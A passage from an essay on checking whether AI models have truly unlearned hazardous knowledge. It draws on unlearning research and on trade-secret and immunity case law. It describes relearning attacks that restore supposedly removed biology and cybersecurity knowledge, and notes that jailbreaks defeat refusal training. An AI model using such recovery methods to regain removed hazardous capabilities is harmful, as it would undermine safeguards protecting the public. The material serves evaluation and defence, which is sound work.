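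Zhou and colleagues propose comparing a model's internal representations before and after unlearning. Their test looks for changes in which units respond to an image, its overall representation, which other images the model represents similarly, and how typical the image is according to the model. At least two of these measures must change more for the forget set than for similar retained images. The test rejected more than 99% of fake cases of unlearning and correctly identified genuine unlearning in roughly 95–99% of cases.

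The first figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the fakes didn't change the internal representations and weren't designed to fool this test. The test also passed the model 84% of the time when the developer had removed only three-quarters of an image category. Zhou and colleagues tested no language models. RMU is an obvious difficulty there, because it changes internal representations a great deal but leaves knowledge that further training can restore.

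Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, want developers to give users evidence of deletion. They measure how much less probable each answer has become since unlearning:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{unlearned}}(y_t)\right]$$

where y_t is one of the answer's n tokens. A model is "auditable" if G clearly separates the forget set from the retain set. None of the 11 existing methods they tested combined this with good forgetting, good performance on retained data and resistance to outsiders trying to detect the deletion.

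Their remedy has two stages. Where the gap is too small, they train the unlearned model until G reaches about 6 on the forget set, which makes a typical token about 400 times less probable than before. Then they use the original model to write answers and the unlearned model to reject any draft for which G is too large. On a benchmark of invented authors, this improved the average result on all four measures. On a set of news articles, where forgotten and retained material overlapped more, average performance on retained data fell from 0.57 to 0.38.

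This method is a filter, and the developer has deliberately trained the evidence of deletion into a second model. The original model still holds the data and writes every answer. That might satisfy a user who only wants her details kept out of the outputs, but it would fail a test like the one in *Kastigar*. Tiwary and colleagues warn against using the method for open-weight models, since anyone with the weights could exploit the gap to recover the deleted data.

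A developer with several tests to choose from can report the one its model passes. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods, warns of this and cites a case in which a model passed one test of unlearning and failed another. The evaluator should therefore choose the tests, and do so before seeing any results.

### Who should have to prove it

*Kastigar* is a better guide than civil law to who should bear the burden of proof. The government has to prove that its evidence came from an independent source because it compelled the testimony and knows how it built its case. An AI developer likewise chose the training data, holds any logs and checkpoints, and is best placed to train a baseline model for comparison. If outsiders had to prove that an output came from the forbidden source, they would often fail because the developer had kept no records.

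Wald's objection still applies, because a developer cannot trace every answer through trillions of tokens, and a burden that nobody can meet would amount to a ban. Her sequence could be adapted so that the developer first produces its data sources, an estimate of what its filters missed, a log with fingerprints deposited during training, and results from a baseline model, even a small one, that was never exposed to the removed material. The evaluator would then look for specific signs of taint, such as correct answers that appear only in the removed documents. If the evaluator found any, the developer would have to account for them question by question, as Williams required for testimony.

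Some of those questions would have no clear answer. That kind of uncertainty helped Altai in its copyright case, but it would have counted against Altai under *Kastigar*. The stricter *Kastigar* rule makes more sense for a claim that a model never learned from hazardous documents, because the developer, unlike the public, can reduce the uncertainty by keeping better records.

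## Measuring how quickly removed knowledge returns

An evaluator who has a model but no reliable records of its training can still retrain it and see how quickly the removed knowledge returns. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described using this method on himself in *Memory* (1885). He learned lists of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite them twice without a mistake, waited between about 20 minutes and a month, then relearned them to the same standard.

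Relearning took him less time than learning had, even after a long interval. He saved about a third of the original time after a day and about a fifth after a month. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, write his measure, called savings, as

$$Q = \frac{L - L_t}{L}$$

where L is the time taken to learn the material at first and L_t is the time taken to relearn it after a delay t. Savings of 0 mean that the first learning no longer helps at all. Savings of 1 mean that there is nothing to relearn.

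Ebbinghaus had timed his first learning. A developer usually can't do this for one subject, because the model learned it from documents scattered through trillions of tokens. The evaluator can use a never-exposed baseline instead. Suppose that the baseline needs 10 million tokens of training to reach a chosen score on the subject, and the unlearned model needs 1 million. Savings are then

$$\frac{10 - 1}{10} = 0.9$$

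or 90%, which would be strong evidence that the unlearned model had kept something useful. If the unlearned model were slower than the baseline, savings would be negative, as they probably would be for a model trained with DETER.

Murre and Chessa point out that amounts of savings can be meaningfully compared only if learning proceeds at a steady rate, as it seems to have done for Ebbinghaus. Models often improve quickly at first and then level off, so the same two models could show savings of 90% at one target score and 40% at another. The evaluator should therefore choose the target score in advance or report savings at several target scores.

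Savings also do not measure the total cost of teaching a model the material. Maiwald and colleagues taught their filtered protein models the missing material for less than $80, so a model with no savings may still be cheap to teach.

### Traces that ordinary tests miss

In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, to imitate the experience of children adopted from abroad. One set of models learned German and then French. Their accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German sentence fell to 25.9%, close to the 25.4% the researchers got by scrambling the input. In French, they became practically as accurate as models trained only on French.

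When the researchers retrained these models on German, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only models. They also needed 12.8% fewer steps than models that had switched from English to French, so the advantage came mainly from the earlier German training rather than from having learned any earlier language. The advantage shrank most when the researchers swapped the models' earliest layers, which process basic features of sound. The models had therefore probably retained information about German sounds more than German vocabulary. Savings can be evidence that a model was exposed to something without being evidence that it kept the part that matters.

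Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, looked for traces of individual facts in a small language model. Zhou taught the model invented facts, such as that Myrorak's element is zoridium, and then trained it on about 3,000 others until it had partly forgotten the first ones. Restoring these facts took about 0.69 fewer updates than teaching comparison facts whose names and answers the model had seen separately but never together. A completely new fact took just under four updates, so the saving was about 18% of that number. Having once learned a wrong answer to the same question gave no detectable advantage, which suggests that the saving came from the fact itself and not from practice with the question.

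The 18% is a rough figure because the new facts came from a separate pool. The model also did somewhat better on the learned facts before relearning began, although the relearning advantage remained when Zhou adjusted for this. The savings in both experiments were real but small. A saving of 14% or 18% would hardly matter to an attacker, but it might matter a great deal to someone checking a developer's claim that a model had never seen certain documents.

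### The head start in trade secret law

Courts make a similar calculation when a company has used a competitor's secret to develop a product sooner. A head-start injunction, also called a springboard injunction, bars the company from using the secret for about as long as lawful development would have taken, so the company gains no time from it.

Circuit Judge Browning (1965) explained in *Winston Research Corporation v. Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company* that the calculation depends on what counts as lawful development. Mincom, a division of the company now known as 3M, spent four years developing a tape recorder with an unusually steady tape speed. In May 1962 the head of the project left to help found Winston Research, which hired many of Mincom's technicians. Winston produced an equally precise machine in about 14 months.

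By then Mincom was about to sell its own machine, and buyers could take it apart and learn how it worked. Mincom wanted a permanent ban on Winston's use of the secrets, while Winston wanted none because the secrets would soon be public. The trial judge imposed a two-year ban from 1 March 1964, about when the secrets became public, and the Ninth Circuit upheld it.

By Ebbinghaus's formula, Winston had saved (48 − 14)/48, or 71%, of Mincom's development time. Mincom relied on the same two figures when it asked for at least three years. Browning instead considered how long an honest competitor would need if it started work once the machine was on sale. Such a competitor would have roughly the information that Winston's engineers had brought with them, so Winston's 14 months were "a fair measure" of that time. He presumed that the trial judge had added the other ten months because outsiders would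 need time to work out how the machine was built and because Winston had delayed Mincom by hiring its key staff.

The 71% also exaggerates how much the secrets helped Winston, since its engineers were experienced. Both machines relied on lighter moving parts, which let the motor correct its speed faster. Any expert could have derived that approach from well-known physics, and the court left Winston free to use it. The court also struck out a ban on using what the engineers had learned about mistakes to avoid, because the ban would have kept them from work they had a right to do. A baseline with less general training than the model under test can inflate the model's savings in the same way.

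Wallace (1974), in *K-2 Ski Company v. Head Ski Co., Inc*, stated more directly that the ban should last as long as Head would have needed to develop its ski lawfully, whether independently or by reverse engineering. K-2 had proved two of the 12 secrets it claimed, and the trial court had set a two-year ban for one and a one-year ban for the other. But a preliminary order had already restrained Head for 27 months, so Wallace sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether any further ban was justified.

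These periods can be much longer. The US International Trade Commission (2021) barred imports of certain batteries made by SK, a rival of LG, for ten years, with some exceptions. It had found that SK would have needed ten years to develop its products without 22 of LG's secrets, according to a passage quoted in Collision Repair Magazine.

A court has to estimate how long lawful development would have taken, but an evaluator with a suitable baseline model can measure the equivalent time by training it. The legal remedy is harder to transfer, because a court cancels a company's head start by making it wait, and nobody can impose a waiting period on strangers who have downloaded a model.

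### Retraining on some facts and testing others

If a model scores higher after retraining on the material it was supposed to have forgotten, it may have recovered old knowledge or learned the material again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this ambiguity by retraining on some of the removed facts and testing on the rest.

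The method depends on choosing facts that nobody could infer from one another. For instance, Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, and Pac-Man came out in 1980. The developer applies unlearning to both facts. The evaluator then trains the model on the date for Juan Carlos and asks when Pac-Man came out. Since the first date gives no clue to the second, a model that now answers such questions well must still contain the answers. Unlearning may have produced a general tendency to avoid the right answer, which training on a few facts then reverses for all of them.

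Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and four sets of facts:

- the years of major events in the 20th century
- questions from MMLU, grouped into categories that share little information
- biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, cut from 3,260 to 785 by removing overlapping questions and those that test skills
- invented people's birthdays, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning

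The experiment used three unlearning methods: gradient ascent balanced by training on a retain set, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The strength of each was set so that accuracy on the retained material fell by no more than 5%. Unlearning used ordinary prose, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions. Each run retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others.

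They gave the original model the same retraining and calculated

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy after retraining}}{\text{original model's accuracy after retraining}}$$

with both accuracies measured on the held-out facts. For the three sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Allowing the unlearning to do more damage didn't help much. When RMU was strong enough to push accuracy on the retained questions down to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the dates.

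The recovery rate for the invented birthdays stayed high with RMU but fell below 35% with the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to undo. They used only one dataset of this kind, but the result is a reason to distrust claims of robust unlearning that rest on facts a model learned just before the experiment.

A recovery rate below 35% may mean that almost no knowledge returned. When Deeb and Roger applied the same retraining to a model that had never learned the birthdays, it scored up to 31.2%, not far above chance. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, a model with no knowledge of the birthdays would have a recovery rate of about 31%.

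An attacker may not even need facts about the removed subject. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that a little training on unrelated material restored much of the hazardous knowledge.

### Methods built to resist recovery

These results are from 2024, and researchers have since designed unlearning methods with such tests in mind. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* offers an explanation of why the older ones failed. A model's internal signals for the forget set vary mostly along a few directions that many documents share. Unlearning mainly changes the signals along these directions, and training on almost any related document pushes them back. In a simplified version of the theory, the share of the change that retraining reverses along one direction is

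$$1 - e^{-c\sigma^2 T}$$

where σ² is how much the signals vary along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Suppose that cσ²T is 3 for a common direction, so that retraining reverses 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variation, the same retraining reverses only 3%.

The paper's method, MCU, leaves out the common directions when it computes the unlearning loss. The combined method adds MCU to two earlier techniques, MLP Breaking and CIR. The table shows accuracy on held-out facts for Llama-3.1-8B.

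| Facts | Original model | RMU: before and after retraining | Combined method: before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology | 64.0% | 26.7%, then 49.8% | 22.8%, then 26.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7%, then 54.6% | 25.9%, then 31.6% |
| Years of events | 68.4% | 33.0%, then 64.3% | 25.9%, then 30.9% |

This is a large improvement, and the combined method did little harm to the model's other knowledge. It kept MMLU scores within about 1.5 points of the original model's 65.1%, while RMU lowered them to between 45.5% and 56.8%.

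CIR, which removes common directions from each weight update, accounted for most of the drop in the biology score after retraining. It lowered the score from 58.8% to 29.7%, and adding MCU lowered it further to 26.4%. Adding MCU to RMU alone lowered the score by just 1.1 points.

The protection also seems to depend on how many retraining steps the attacker can run, since under the formula a hundred times as many would reverse 95% of the change along the rarer direction too. The paper argues that in practice retraining may never restore such directions reliably, because different documents shift the model differently along them. That argument relies on a simplified model of training, and the paper leaves jailbreaks and compression to future work.

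### A worked example

In an invented example, a model answers 75% of questions about a hazardous subject correctly before unlearning and 30% afterward. An evaluator then retrains it on some of the removed facts, and its accuracy on the rest rises to 70%. A baseline model that had never seen any of these facts reaches 35% after the same retraining.

If retraining leaves the original model at 75%, Deeb and Roger's recovery rate is 70/75, or 93%. Taking the baseline into account gives

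$$\frac{70 - 35}{75 - 35} = 0.875$$

so about seven-eighths of the advantage that the original model had over the baseline has come back. The unlearning mostly hid the knowledge, and the model fails. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change | What the evaluator should conclude |
|---|---|
| The unlearned model reaches only 36% after retraining | This effort brought back nothing detectable |
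| The baseline reaches 68% after retraining | The retraining probably taught the answers, so the test reveals little about what the model had kept |
| The original model scored only 40% before unlearning | The first test probably underestimated what the model knew |
| The unlearned model scored 60% before retraining | The unlearning hardly worked even on the surface, and the model still fails |

A developer would be most likely to advertise the 30% figure, but it is the least important one. Even if it had been 25% or 60%, the model would have reached 70% after retraining, compared with 35% for the baseline.

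A baseline of 68% would also mean that a little training could make an unexposed model almost as capable, which better unlearning couldn't fix.

The third row shows why Deeb and Roger also retrain the original model. A model may contain more knowledge than its test score reflects, perhaps because it has had little training on the question format. If retraining raised the original model's score from 40% to 75%, the evaluator should use 75% in the formula.

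Chance also affects the scores. Deeb and Roger tested two groups of 157 questions, which gives each score a margin of error of up to about 5.5 percentage points. For the difference between two models, the margin is up to about 8 points. Scores of 36% and 35% are therefore indistinguishable, but a gap of 35 points is far too large to be due to chance. To detect a difference of three points reliably, an evaluator could need more than 2,000 questions.

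### Designing the test

A recovery test can pass a poorly unlearned model because the retraining was too weak. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared several ways of retraining unlearned models. One common training algorithm, at the setting used, recovered nothing from any of them. Another damaged every model so badly that the scores meant little. Some models looked robust when retrained only on material they were supposed to remember, but recovered most of the forgotten content once the retraining included some of the forget set.

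An evaluator can guard against a weak test by trying it on a model that certainly still has the knowledge. Deeb and Roger made such a model by teaching it invented birthdays through changes to only the first half of its layers, then hiding some of those birthdays through changes to only the second half. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. If a test doesn't detect knowledge that the evaluator hid on purpose, its failure to detect any in the developer's model is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

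A test that retrains the model too little may miss what a determined attacker could do. Too much retraining teaches the subject to both the unlearned model and the baseline, so the difference between them disappears. In Zhou's experiment, the advantage of earlier learning peaked after about two updates and had almost gone by the sixteenth. Reporting scores after different amounts of retraining avoids both errors.

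Evaluators can avoid mistaking new learning for recovery by testing the model on facts left out of the retraining. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its unlearning method performed worse when the researchers retrained models on the forget set. This result is useful if attackers can get the same material, but it doesn't establish how much the models had kept, since they may have learned the facts again from the retraining data.

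The baseline shows how much of a gain comes from guessing, practice with the format or general knowledge. Two baselines will differ by chance, so the margin for a pass has to allow for this. Zhou planned to treat two models as equivalent if their answers differed by no more than 0.03 on a certain scale. He then found that models with the same history, trained with different random seeds, differed by at least 0.040 on average, so they would not have counted as equivalent under his original rule.

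The evaluator should try several training settings and report the one that restores the knowledge fastest. Otherwise a model can pass just because it resists one setting. Deeb and Roger tried six step sizes in their main tests. They ran a wider search on a model protected by RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult, and recovered about as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. The search should also include rescaling the weights, as Rosati and colleagues did. The baseline needs an equally thorough search, because the best of many attempts will look better than a single attempt even when there is nothing to recover.

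Removed knowledge can also fail to return because unlearning has damaged the whole model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a relearning attack on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on the forgotten material rose by 27 percentage points for the version made with RMU and by 30 for one made with a variant of RMU. Some other versions recovered little because their general behaviour had collapsed, which is another reason to test unrelated subjects.

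Developers may optimise for whatever test evaluators adopt. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) already proposes slow relearning as a measure of success, and its methods score well on that measure with image classifiers. The evaluator should keep some of the test settings secret until the developer has submitted the model, to prevent tuning to one known procedure.

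### When nothing comes back

Recovering removed knowledge is stronger evidence than failing to recover it. If held-out facts return and the baseline can't answer questions about them, the model almost certainly kept them. If they don't return, the evaluator has learned only that the attempts so far did not work.

Deeb and Roger note that their test could miss knowledge if an unlearning method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, because retraining on some facts might then do nothing to uncover the others. They consider the test adequate for the methods they studied, but it could fail on a method designed to defeat it. Prompting the model or compressing its weights might also bring out knowledge that retraining had missed.

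The test also doesn't work well for skills. An evaluator can separate the dates of two events, but can't easily split programming ability into two halves so that training on one doesn't improve the other. Deeb and Roger removed the skill-based questions from WMDP for this reason. Much of the danger in a hazardous capability may lie in skills such as finding the error in a failed procedure, and a model could pass the test on facts while keeping those skills. To test a skill, the evaluator has to retrain the model on the whole ability and compare how quickly it learns with how quickly a baseline does, as Lee and colleagues did with Korean and arithmetic. It is then unclear again whether the model is recovering the skill or learning it anew, and the result depends heavily on how well the baseline matches the model.

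If a model stays on its developer's servers, an evaluator can retest it whenever someone invents a better attack, and the developer can withdraw it if it fails. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it, so it also has to withstand attacks invented after the test.

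## Predicting whether a person who still knows will use it

When a recovery test brings back knowledge that was supposed to be removed, the evaluator knows the model kept it but still has to judge how likely that knowledge is to cause harm. Courts face a similar problem when a senior manager joins a competitor. Nobody seriously claims she has forgotten her old firm's plans, so the court has to predict whether she will use them. Courts that accept the inevitable disclosure doctrine may keep her out of the new job for a time, while others refuse to restrict anyone's work based on a prediction of misuse alone.

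### PepsiCo's manager and Gatorade

William Redmond worked for PepsiCo's North American drinks division for ten years. By 1994 he ran its California business, which brought in more than $500 million a year. Judge Flaum described what Redmond knew in *PepsiCo, Inc. v. Redmond* (1995), which the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, publishes in full. Redmond had attended the meeting where managers received the company's latest three-year strategy. He knew how it planned to price its drinks in particular areas, and he had helped draft some of its "attack plans" for spending extra money against rival brands in chosen markets. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but not a non-compete agreement.

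In November 1994 Redmond accepted a job at Quaker Oats. Quaker owned Gatorade, the leading sports drink, and had just bought Snapple. He was to combine the distribution of the two brands and then manage their promotion and sales. PepsiCo sued within days.

Redmond and Quaker argued that Redmond would only carry out an existing plan, and that PepsiCo's distribution secrets were useless to Quaker because it relied on independent distributors, while PepsiCo delivered to shops itself. Redmond also offered to consult Quaker's lawyers and step aside from any decision that might involve PepsiCo's information. But the existing plan consisted of one distribution agreement and a two-page summary of terms, for a network of more than 300 distributors.

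PepsiCo mainly feared that Quaker would anticipate its moves, which Quaker could do without copying anything. Flaum compared PepsiCo to a coach whose player takes the playbook and joins the opposing team before a big game. The trial judge had concluded that Redmond would necessarily rely on PepsiCo's secrets unless he had an "uncanny ability to compartmentalize information".

The trial judge also distrusted Redmond. On the day Redmond accepted Quaker's offer, he told PepsiCo's head of human resources that he had not accepted it, and he described a grander job than the one he was taking. He told other colleagues that he was leaning "60/40" towards going. The judge called some of his statements "out and out lies" and reasoned that, once Redmond was at Quaker, his word would be the only practical check on whether he was using the secrets.

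Flaum was less sure about this, since Redmond might only have been trying to improve his position in a pay negotiation. Flaum still upheld the finding because the trial judge had heard the witnesses. The trial judge had copied most of his ruling, including typing errors, from PepsiCo's proposed text, but he had reached the findings on candour himself.

The order kept Redmond out of the Quaker job until the end of May 1995, about six months, and permanently barred him from using or disclosing PepsiCo's secrets. Flaum did not think that knowing a company's secrets and taking a similar job were enough to justify such an order. He contrasted the case with an earlier one in which a company complained that former employees knew its business and had entered the same field. The judge in that case wrote that the company had shown only that they could misuse its secrets and that it feared they would,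 which was "not enough."

### The evidence on a laptop

In *DoubleClick Inc. v. Henderson* (1997), Justice DeGrasse of the Supreme Court, New York County, a trial court, had better evidence of what the defendants intended. David Henderson and Jeffrey Dickey planned a competing company while they were senior executives at DoubleClick, which sold advertising space on websites. DoubleClick learned of the plan, dismissed Henderson and searched his company laptop.

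The laptop held a draft business plan with visitor numbers and sales figures for websites in DoubleClick's network. The two men had emailed the draft to an outside consultant. Another document suggested telling DoubleClick's largest client that DoubleClick was keeping too much of the advertising revenue. Henderson said he had decided against this aggressive approach and would not disparage his old employer. DeGrasse noticed that Henderson never said he would not use DoubleClick's confidential figures.

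DeGrasse thought it unlikely that the two could "eradicate" DoubleClick's secrets from their minds. He took the word from *Lumex v. Highsmith*, a case about a marketing manager who left one maker of exercise machines for another. *The Two Faces of Inevitable Disclosure* (Starr and Blank, 2001) explains that the judge there kept the manager out of his new job for six months, even though he and his new employer both meant to behave honestly. However, the judge was enforcing an agreement not to compete that the manager had signed.

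Henderson had made no such promise, and Starr and Blank think the misuse shown by the laptop decided his case. DeGrasse said that inevitable disclosure only "bolstered" his finding of actual misuse. Starr and Blank describe the doctrine as an evidentiary presumption, a conclusion that a court draws from other facts when it lacks direct proof. They think courts apply it without a non-compete agreement only when the employee has been dishonest in some way.

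DoubleClick had asked for a ban of at least a year. DeGrasse limited it to six months, because internet advertising changed so quickly that the men's knowledge would soon lose its value. He also let them work for companies that sold internet advertising, as long as they gave no advice about that part of the business.

### The factors in EarthWeb

Mark Schlack had a similar job as a vice president at EarthWeb, which ran websites for computer professionals. In 1999 he resigned to join ITworld.com, a rival site that had not yet launched. EarthWeb admitted it had no evidence that he had taken documents. One of its main worries was that he remembered its technical mistakes and could help his new employer avoid them.

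The federal court in New York refused to stop him. In *EarthWeb, Inc. v. Schlack*, it described inevitable disclosure as "an exceedingly narrow path through judicially disfavored territory". Without evidence of actual misuse, it said, judges should apply the doctrine only in the rarest cases, after considering:

- whether the two employers compete directly with very similar products or services
- whether the new job is so close to the old one that the employee could not reasonably do it without the secrets
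- whether the secrets are highly valuable to both employers

The kind of industry and secrets involved may also matter. Schlack's new employer planned to write more than 70% of its material itself, while at EarthWeb he had mostly chosen material to license or buy from others. EarthWeb was also about to replace much of its software, so his knowledge of that software might soon be out of date.

Kahnke, Bundy and Liebman (2008), in *Doctrine of Inevitable Disclosure*, found that some courts also consider bad faith by the employee or the new employer, and what the new employer has done to protect the old one's secrets. They cite *Barilla America v. Wright* for the distinction between threatened misuse, which concerns what an employee intends to do, and inevitable disclosure, which concerns what may happen despite her good intentions. Redmond's lies were evidence about his intentions, but gave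 little evidence of whether an honest manager could have kept PepsiCo's plans out of his decisions.

### The case against predicting

California's courts reject the doctrine. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), the state's Court of Appeal called it an "after-the-fact covenant not to compete", according to FindLaw. California law voids most non-compete agreements, even ones an employee has signed. According to WilmerHale's *Narrowing of Trade Secret Protection under California Law*, the court reasoned that the doctrine restricts a person's employment as well as her use of secrets, without her consent and without payment. Weil's *The Inevitable Disclosure of Trade Secrets* lists Maryland, Florida, Virginia and Louisiana among the other states whose courts have rejected it.

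This objection is strong because an employee who signs only a confidentiality agreement may discover years later that a court will treat it as a non-compete, when it is too late to bargain over the length of the restriction or ask for more money. The *EarthWeb* court worried that even the risk of a lawsuit could discourage people from changing jobs. Courts also have no good way to learn whether their predictions are accurate, because when they keep someone from starting a job, no one can observe whether that person would have misused a secret in it.

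The best argument for the doctrine is that an order against using a secret is hard to enforce when the use happens in someone's head. A New York court made this point in 1919, when an employee who knew Kodak's secret manufacturing processes joined a competitor. The court thought he would pass on some of what he knew merely by doing the work he was trained for. Starr and Blank add that the doctrine protects employers against people cunning enough to leave no evidence. That may be so, but such a rule will also restrict people who have done nothing wrong. Some courts reduce the unfairness by making the old employer pay the employee's salary during the ban.

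Congress took a position close to California's in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Under the Act, a court may restrain threatened misuse but may not prevent someone from taking a job. Any conditions it sets on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misuse and "not merely on the information the person knows". Companies can still sue under state law, so an order like Redmond's remains possible in states that accept the doctrine.

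### Two lawsuits against OpenAI

A company doesn't misappropriate a rival's trade secrets merely by hiring people who know them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI over trade secrets after some xAI employees moved there. In June 2026 a federal court dismissed the case because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI obtained or used its secrets. The dismissal was with prejudice, which means that xAI cannot bring the same claims again.

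Apple made more specific allegations when it sued OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware unit and two former Apple employees in July 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reports Apple's claim that the two men used its confidential information to help OpenAI develop hardware and taught new recruits how to avoid scrutiny when leaving Apple. Apple later said it suspected at least 11 more former employees of keeping or using its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. OpenAI denies wrongdoing and says it has no need for Apple's secrets.

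On 14 October the judge, Edward Davila, said he was "highly likely" to bar former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's secrets, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). He was less willing to order an inspection of every device and storage system that held the secrets. Apple's lawyer replied that OpenAI had only a few "bad apples", not 400. OpenAI had agreed not to use the disputed information and to have 14 employees' devices copied, according to *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (Levytam, 2026).

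In late October, Davila ordered OpenAI to give Apple more information about its recruitment and its employees' devices (AppleInsider, *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information*, 2026). In November, OpenAI filed 12 counterclaims accusing Apple of pressuring the companies' shared suppliers and reading a former engineer's messages (Pritchard, *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Suppliers and a Former Engineer's iCloud*, 2026).

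The order Davila said he was likely to make would leave everyone in their jobs. Hundreds of people have moved from Apple to OpenAI, and most of them presumably remember something confidential. A rule that presumed misuse from knowledge alone would cover them all, while the agreed search covers 14.

### Applying the factors to a model

An evaluator could ask similar questions about a model that still has hazardous knowledge.

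| Factor | For a worker | For a model |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the work | Does the new job call for the old employer's secrets? | Do the tasks that people give the model call for the removed knowledge? |
| Value of the secret | What is it worth to each firm? | How much harm could the model's help cause, beyond what people can do without it? |
| Past conduct | Has she lied or copied files? | Has the model given hazardous help, in tests or in real use? |
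| Safeguards | What has the new employer done to keep the secrets out? | What filters, account checks and monitoring does the developer use? |

The first factor is most useful for a model with a narrow job. If a company uses a model only to sort insurance claims, and its software accepts no other requests, knowledge of dangerous biology is unlikely to matter. A model that helps run a biology laboratory is much closer to Redmond's position. It could use the knowledge to choose between two experiments or to spot why one had failed, and its answer might contain nothing that a filter would flag as hazardous. An evaluator could give the same tasks to a baseline model that was never exposed to the knowledge. If the baseline does as well, the retained knowledge is probably making little difference.

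For a general-purpose assistant, though, the factor is little help in predicting use. Redmond was to have only one job, although he and Quaker disagreed about exactly what it would be. A chatbot does whatever job each user gives it, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can give it a job that its developer has forbidden. An evaluator should therefore assume that some users will ask for what the developer tried to remove.

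Severity replaces commercial value, and it depends partly on how long the knowledge stays dangerous. DeGrasse's ban could end after six months because the defendants' information would be stale by then. Knowledge of a software flaw also becomes much less dangerous once most people have installed the fix. But a method for growing a dangerous virus may work for decades, so waiting would do little good.

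An evaluator's greatest advantage over a judge is evidence of past conduct. Redmond's trial judge had to predict his behaviour from a few conversations about a job offer. An evaluator can make thousands of attempts to get hazardous help from a model and count how many succeed. A model's assurance that it will refuse is even weaker evidence than Redmond's promise to consult Quaker's lawyers, since refusal training requires a model to withhold knowledge it still has, and jailbreaks regularly defeat that training. The developer's honesty matters more. If the developer hid a bad result from a recovery test, an evaluator has good reason to distrust its other results, although a developer's honesty, like Redmond's, is little evidence of whether the knowledge will stay unused.

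Large numbers of users make rare failures important. Suppose that each attempt to extract hazardous help succeeds with probability *p*. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is one in 100,000, the chance of at least one success is about 0.1% in a hundred attempts and more than 99.99% in a million. An engineer makes a limited number of decisions in her new job, so she may well never misuse a secret. A widely used model can face many more attempts, so "inevitable" can be close to literally true.

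If all *m* test attempts fail, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that *p* is below about 3/*m*. After 3,000 failures, *p* could still be as high as 0.1%, and ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 failures. These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but real attackers learn from their failures and share what works, so the true risk could be higher. However, one useful answer is rarely enough to build a weapon.

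### How readily to presume danger

Courts hesitate to act on predictions mainly because the person they restrict needs to earn a living and may have done nothing wrong. A model doesn't earn a living, so the nearest equivalent is its users' interest in a useful tool, which deserves some weight. But a user who loses access to one model can often switch to another, while an engineer whom a court bars from her field may find no comparable work.

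A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *q* be the chance that retained knowledge leads to serious harm if nobody restricts its use, *H* the size of that harm, *r* the share of it that a restriction would prevent, and *C* the cost of the restriction. If the aim is to keep expected losses low, restricting is worthwhile when

$$q > \frac{C}{rH}$$

If an employee's misuse of a secret would cost her old firm $10 million, and keeping her out of a job would cost her and everyone else $2 million, a ban that prevented all the harm would be worthwhile only if the chance of misuse exceeded 20%. For a model that might contribute to a $50 billion disaster, a restriction costing $50 million would be worthwhile if the chance of its contributing exceeded 0.1%. If other models offered similar help, so that the restriction prevented only a fifth of the harm, the threshold would be 0.5%.

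These numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate *q* for a biological attack with much confidence. Restricting a model could also cost far more than $50 million. If the same knowledge made the model valuable for developing vaccines and the restriction cost $5 billion, the threshold would be 10% even if the restriction prevented all the harm. Still, the example suggests that an evaluator should require much less evidence of future misuse than a court does when the possible harm is very large.

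If an evaluator can recover knowledge of a severe hazard from an open-weight model, the evaluator should normally presume that the model is dangerous. The developer could rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that the model helps people no more than freely available sources do. If the model runs on the developer's servers and does one unrelated task, the evaluator should need some sign that people could get at the knowledge before presuming danger. Where the possible harm is modest, the rule in *EarthWeb* seems about right, and the evaluator should wait for evidence of use.

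The presumption should cover only knowledge that could contribute to the hazard and that a suitable baseline lacks. Otherwise it would apply to any model that had learned ordinary biology, and an evaluator could block almost anything by calling misuse inevitable. The *EarthWeb* court had a similar concern about employers, who could use a vague standard against any employee who left.

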